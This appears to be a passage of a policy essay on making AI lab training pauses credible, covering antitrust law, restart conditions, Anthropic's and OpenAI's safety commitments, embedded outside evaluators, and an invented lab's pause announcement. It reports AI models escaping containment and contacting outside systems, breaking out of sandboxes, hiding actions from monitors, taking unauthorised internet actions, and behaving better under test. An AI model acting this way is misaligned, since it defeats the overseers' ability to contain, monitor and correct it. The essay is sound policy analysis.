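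This helps less if the lab can choose among many plans. With ten proposals in circulation, a cynical lab would endorse whichever burdened its competitors most, and it could finance the think tanks it agreed with. The lab would be more persuasive if it named an independent panel before pausing and promised to support whatever the panel recommended. Amodei has promised less. In his December post he said that Anthropic would support bills that fit its principles or try to amend them, and a company can gain a lot from a small amendment.

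Outsiders may also ask for more than a lab will accept. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A lab that disagreed could not honestly endorse his plan.

### Pausing together, and antitrust law

If several labs paused at the same time, none would lose ground to the others, and they wouldn't need a new law to protect them. But a joint pause could be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe.

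Suppose two labs each spend 30 on a new model to win customers from the other. If both succeed equally, neither gains customers. A lab that stopped alone would save 30 but might lose customers worth 50. If both stop, each keeps its customers and saves 30, while the public goes without two better models. A cartel that limits production works in much the same way.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on agreements simply to produce less. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. A promise by several labs to stop training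 for six months could face the same objection.

Labs would have a better chance of defending a shared safety standard that left them free to compete in other ways. For example, they could agree not to train a model until they could protect its weights to a certain level. A lab that met the standard early could start training early. An agreement that made every lab wait the same number of weeks, whether or not it was ready, would look more like a limit on output.

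Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. An antitrust exemption would help labs that wanted to collude, as Sacks feared, but labs that sincerely wanted to pause together might need one too.

Support from officials would reduce the legal risk but not remove it. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government was planning. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which it closed the next year without action. Even if the government declined to prosecute a joint pause, customers or excluded competitors could sue.

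The law gives companies much more freedom to lobby together. Since a 1961 case about railway companies campaigning against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint efforts to win legislation, even when the companies want to hurt their competitors. Labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow everyone down, but they may break the law if they privately agree to slow down themselves. This gives sincere labs another reason to ask for binding rules, but it also makes asking one of the safest options for a cynical lab.

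A narrow antitrust exemption would make a joint pause look less like collusion. Congress could require the labs to publish the whole agreement, limit it to certain kinds of training, and set an end date. The labs would still have to compete on price and could not discuss customers or wages. Regulators could also refuse to extend the pause unless the labs had used the time for the safety work they promised.

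## Public conditions for resuming, and outside oversight

A lab that pauses alone has no regulator to decide when it may restart, but it can publish conditions in advance and promise not to restart until it meets them. This makes a pause harder to fake, because the lab can't restart whenever it likes without breaking its promise, and outsiders can check whether it has met the conditions.

In the earlier example, a cynical lab loses 1 for each week it halts training and gains 6 if it is believed. Suppose it says it will pause until it feels ready, then restarts after two weeks. It comes out 4 ahead, and nobody can show that it broke its word. Now suppose it has published criteria that take ten weeks of work to meet. If it meets them, it ends up 4 behind. If it restarts after two weeks and loses all the trust it had gained, it ends up 2 behind. Either way, it would have done better not to pause.

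This works only if outsiders notice and care about an early restart. If the lab lost only half the trust, it would still have a net gain of 1 (6 − 2 − 3).

### Four ways to end a pause

| When training restarts | What outsiders can check | How a cynical lab could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Whether it restarted early | Choose a date that suits its schedule |
| When the lab is satisfied | Almost nothing | Restart when convenient |
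| When the lab passes a published test | The result, if the lab reports it honestly | Choose an easy test, or retake it until it passes |
| When an outside judge confirms the pass | The judge's verdict and reasons | Choose a friendly judge |

A fixed date is the easiest condition to check, but it arrives whether or not the lab has finished the safety work. A lab that uses its own judgement to decide when to resume can respond to surprises, which is useful if the lab is sincere, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

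The end of Anthropic's November delay depends on a date and on the company's own judgement. The January date can only move later, so outsiders could call a December start a broken promise. To judge a start after that date, they would need to know how much Anthropic's security and alignment must improve, and Anthropic decides whether its progress is good enough.

After the August pauses, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing". A lab could make its restart predictable by fixing a date, or verifiable by making it depend on a test with an outside judge. It could offer some of both by naming an earliest date and a test, though nobody could then predict exactly when it would restart.

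### The promise Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and set required safeguards for each. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. This was in effect a conditional pause announced years ahead, which the company could end only by catching up on safeguards.

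However, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and could amend the policy. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, about a week before it released its first model under the third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

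The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the promise to pause alone. Under the new wording, Anthropic would delay development if it believed it had a significant lead and also believed the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports, some with outside review.

Anthropic justified the change partly by arguing that stopping alone would help nobody. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company couldn't reach the highest level of security without government help. These two practical objections to the 2023 promise are reasonable, but the new condition is much easier to escape, because Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant and can nearly always say in a close race that it isn't.

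The timing also looks bad because Anthropic dropped the promise six weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, around when keeping it might first have become expensive. Defenders of the revision said it added more outside review. Critics replied that the reviewers never force the company to make a costly decision.

In the example above, the revision probably means that a broken promise would lose Anthropic half the trust rather than all of it. The November delay is some evidence in the company's favour, since Anthropic stopped even though its policy no longer promised that it would. That suggests the company is willing to pause but wants to stay free to decide when.

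### What OpenAI published when it restarted

OpenAI's September pause followed a model's escape from containment on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

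OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and said it would first validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the escape and planned a new one, which is a real loss, though outsiders can't tell how large.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was about six days after it announced the pause. Even if the company had stopped everything on the day of the escape, the pause would have lasted only 11 days, shorter than the fixed two weeks in August. OpenAI reported the restart on October 23, so for three weeks people could reasonably have believed training was still on hold.

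OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and a large test in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws. The models also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers then released updated versions and a public record of the problem, so outsiders can confirm that the testing found a real flaw.

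They can't confirm that it was enough. OpenAI chose the tests, marked them and decided it had passed. The day before OpenAI reported the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. The two groups had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg notes that the groups had not verified the fixes.

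OpenAI used similar wording in August. After the two-week pause, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

Labs can write stricter conditions than these. When Anthropic moved product engineers to security work in the spring, it gave each team "strict exit criteria" to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic's account does not list the criteria. Publishing all of them might have helped attackers, but the company could have published some or let an outsider confirm that the teams had met them.

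### What outside reviewers could see, publish and stop

Outside reviewers used to test mainly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the deeper evaluation it recommends. But the argument is sound, and it applies more strongly to a pause in pretraining, when there may be no finished model to test.

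Outside evaluators got better access to AI companies in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study what models could get away with inside those companies, and one of its testers worked inside Anthropic for the study. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals.

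The amount reviewers could publish varied a good deal. In a pilot review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm some assumptions behind its safety argument, but METR could not publish the answers. After a test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report, and only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted copy. The Opus 4.6 review was better in this respect because METR assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but they had an outside opinion on whether Anthropic was withholding too much.

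METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it should be able to survive losing a lab's goodwill.

Independence depends on personal ties as well as money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

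Government institutes are publicly funded and more independent of the labs, but they too depended on the labs to act on their findings. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI decided which to fix and how. Testing also carries risks. In August 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given internet access for one of the institute's tests, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during that test.

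None of these reviewers could stop a training run. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, but it used an order about foreign users, and the model was already on sale.

### Embedded evaluators

In the September proposal that Gyges quotes, Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

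In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun this work. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

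Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Its other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, fits that standard poorly because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

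In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

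Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that these terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom and will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

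The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

That goes too far for a pause. Evaluators can report that a lab has restarted early without having the power to stop it. Six people with employee-level access would very likely notice a frontier pretraining run, and it is much easier to tell whether a run has started than whether a model is safe. If a lab removed them halfway through a pause, the public would learn something from that too. Anthropic could try this in January by asking METR to publish its opinion of the company's progress before pretraining begins.

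### A sample announcement

The following announcement is invented, as is Larkspur, a lab about the size of Anthropic. METR has not agreed to the role described in it.

> From February 1, Larkspur will not run any training job above 10^25 operations, though we will keep selling our current models and running smaller experiments. We will not restart before May 1, and then only when METR confirms in writing that we have met three conditions. First, security testers chosen by METR, starting with an ordinary employee's access, must fail to copy a model's weights in six weeks of trying. In January they succeeded in nine days. Second, our monitors must catch at least 95 of 100 unauthorised actions that METR secretly plants in our agents' work, and our automatic shutdown must end each of the caught runs within five minutes. We may take this test twice. In January our monitors caught 81. Third, METR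 must have checked our fix for every severe flaw it found in our training systems. Every Monday we will list each training job above 10^23 operations, with its purpose, dates and number of chips, and our cloud suppliers will confirm the totals. We have given $2 billion to an independent trustee, who will give it to universities for AI safety research if we restart without METR's confirmation. METR will receive none of it, and we do not pay METR. We will publish any change to these terms 30 days ahead, with METR's opinion, and if we restart under a change METR opposes, we lose the $2 billion.

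The second condition needs many planted actions. Monitors that catch 90% of such actions on average would have about a 6% chance of catching 95 or more out of 100, while monitors that catch 98% would almost always pass. If METR planted only 20 actions and required 19 catches, the weaker monitors would pass 39% of the time. The limit on attempts matters too, because six attempts at the 100-action test would give the weaker monitors a 30% chance of passing at least once.

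The penalty has to exceed what Larkspur could gain by restarting early. In the earlier estimate, each week of delay cost Anthropic about $120 million in profit. At that rate, restarting eight weeks early would save just under $1 billion, so a $2 billion penalty should deter it. But $2 billion would be far too little in the estimate's extreme case, where the delay holds back all later growth.

### How the announcement could fail

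Larkspur helped set the conditions and knows its own systems better than anyone, so it could have chosen tests it was about to pass anyway. Publishing January's failures helps to counter that suspicion, but a cynical lab could fail on purpose, for instance by leaving its best monitor switched off. Evaluators who already worked inside the lab would have a fair chance of noticing. Larkspur could also ask for an easier standard later, much as Anthropic narrowed its own in May 2025, but it would lose the money unless METR agreed.

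METR might agree too readily. Its staff would know that they could lose access the following year if their verdict was harsh, and some would be judging their friends. METR might also be too strict. Many professional AI evaluators think AI is very dangerous, and one who believed that nobody should train the next model could keep finding severe flaws. Larkspur's investors would certainly accuse the evaluators of this bias. A government institute might be a better judge, but it would face political pressure. With either judge, the lab would still be partly policing itself because it made the choice.

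The announcement also doesn't address the most important question, whether the next model will be safe. Its conditions cover theft and monitoring because testers can measure those now. They have no comparable test of whether a model's goals are benign, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Larkspur could therefore pass every test and then train a dangerous model. Lifland thinks the state of the science makes contested judgement calls about blocking models unavoidable, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

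This objection matters more for safety than for credibility. A lab that gives up three months and puts $2 billion at risk has shown that it takes the danger seriously, even if its tests measure the wrong things. But the public might mistake passing the tests for proof that the next model is safe, and the lab would have little reason to correct that mistake.

Fixed tests can also push a lab into a bad decision. Suppose Larkspur meets its conditions in May but has just seen an experimental model behave in a frightening new way. The conditions are only a minimum, so it can wait, but its investors will ask why it is still losing money after passing. Or suppose a careless competitor is about to overtake Larkspur, and it honestly believes that restarting before meeting its conditions would make the world safer. Anthropic's 2024 amendment was meant for roughly that situation, but a cynical lab could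 use the same excuse at almost any time.

The $2 billion penalty deals with this better than a flat ban would, because Larkspur can still restart by paying it. A sincere lab would probably pay in a real emergency, but so would a cynical lab that valued its lead at more than $2 billion, which is quite possible for a company of Anthropic's size.
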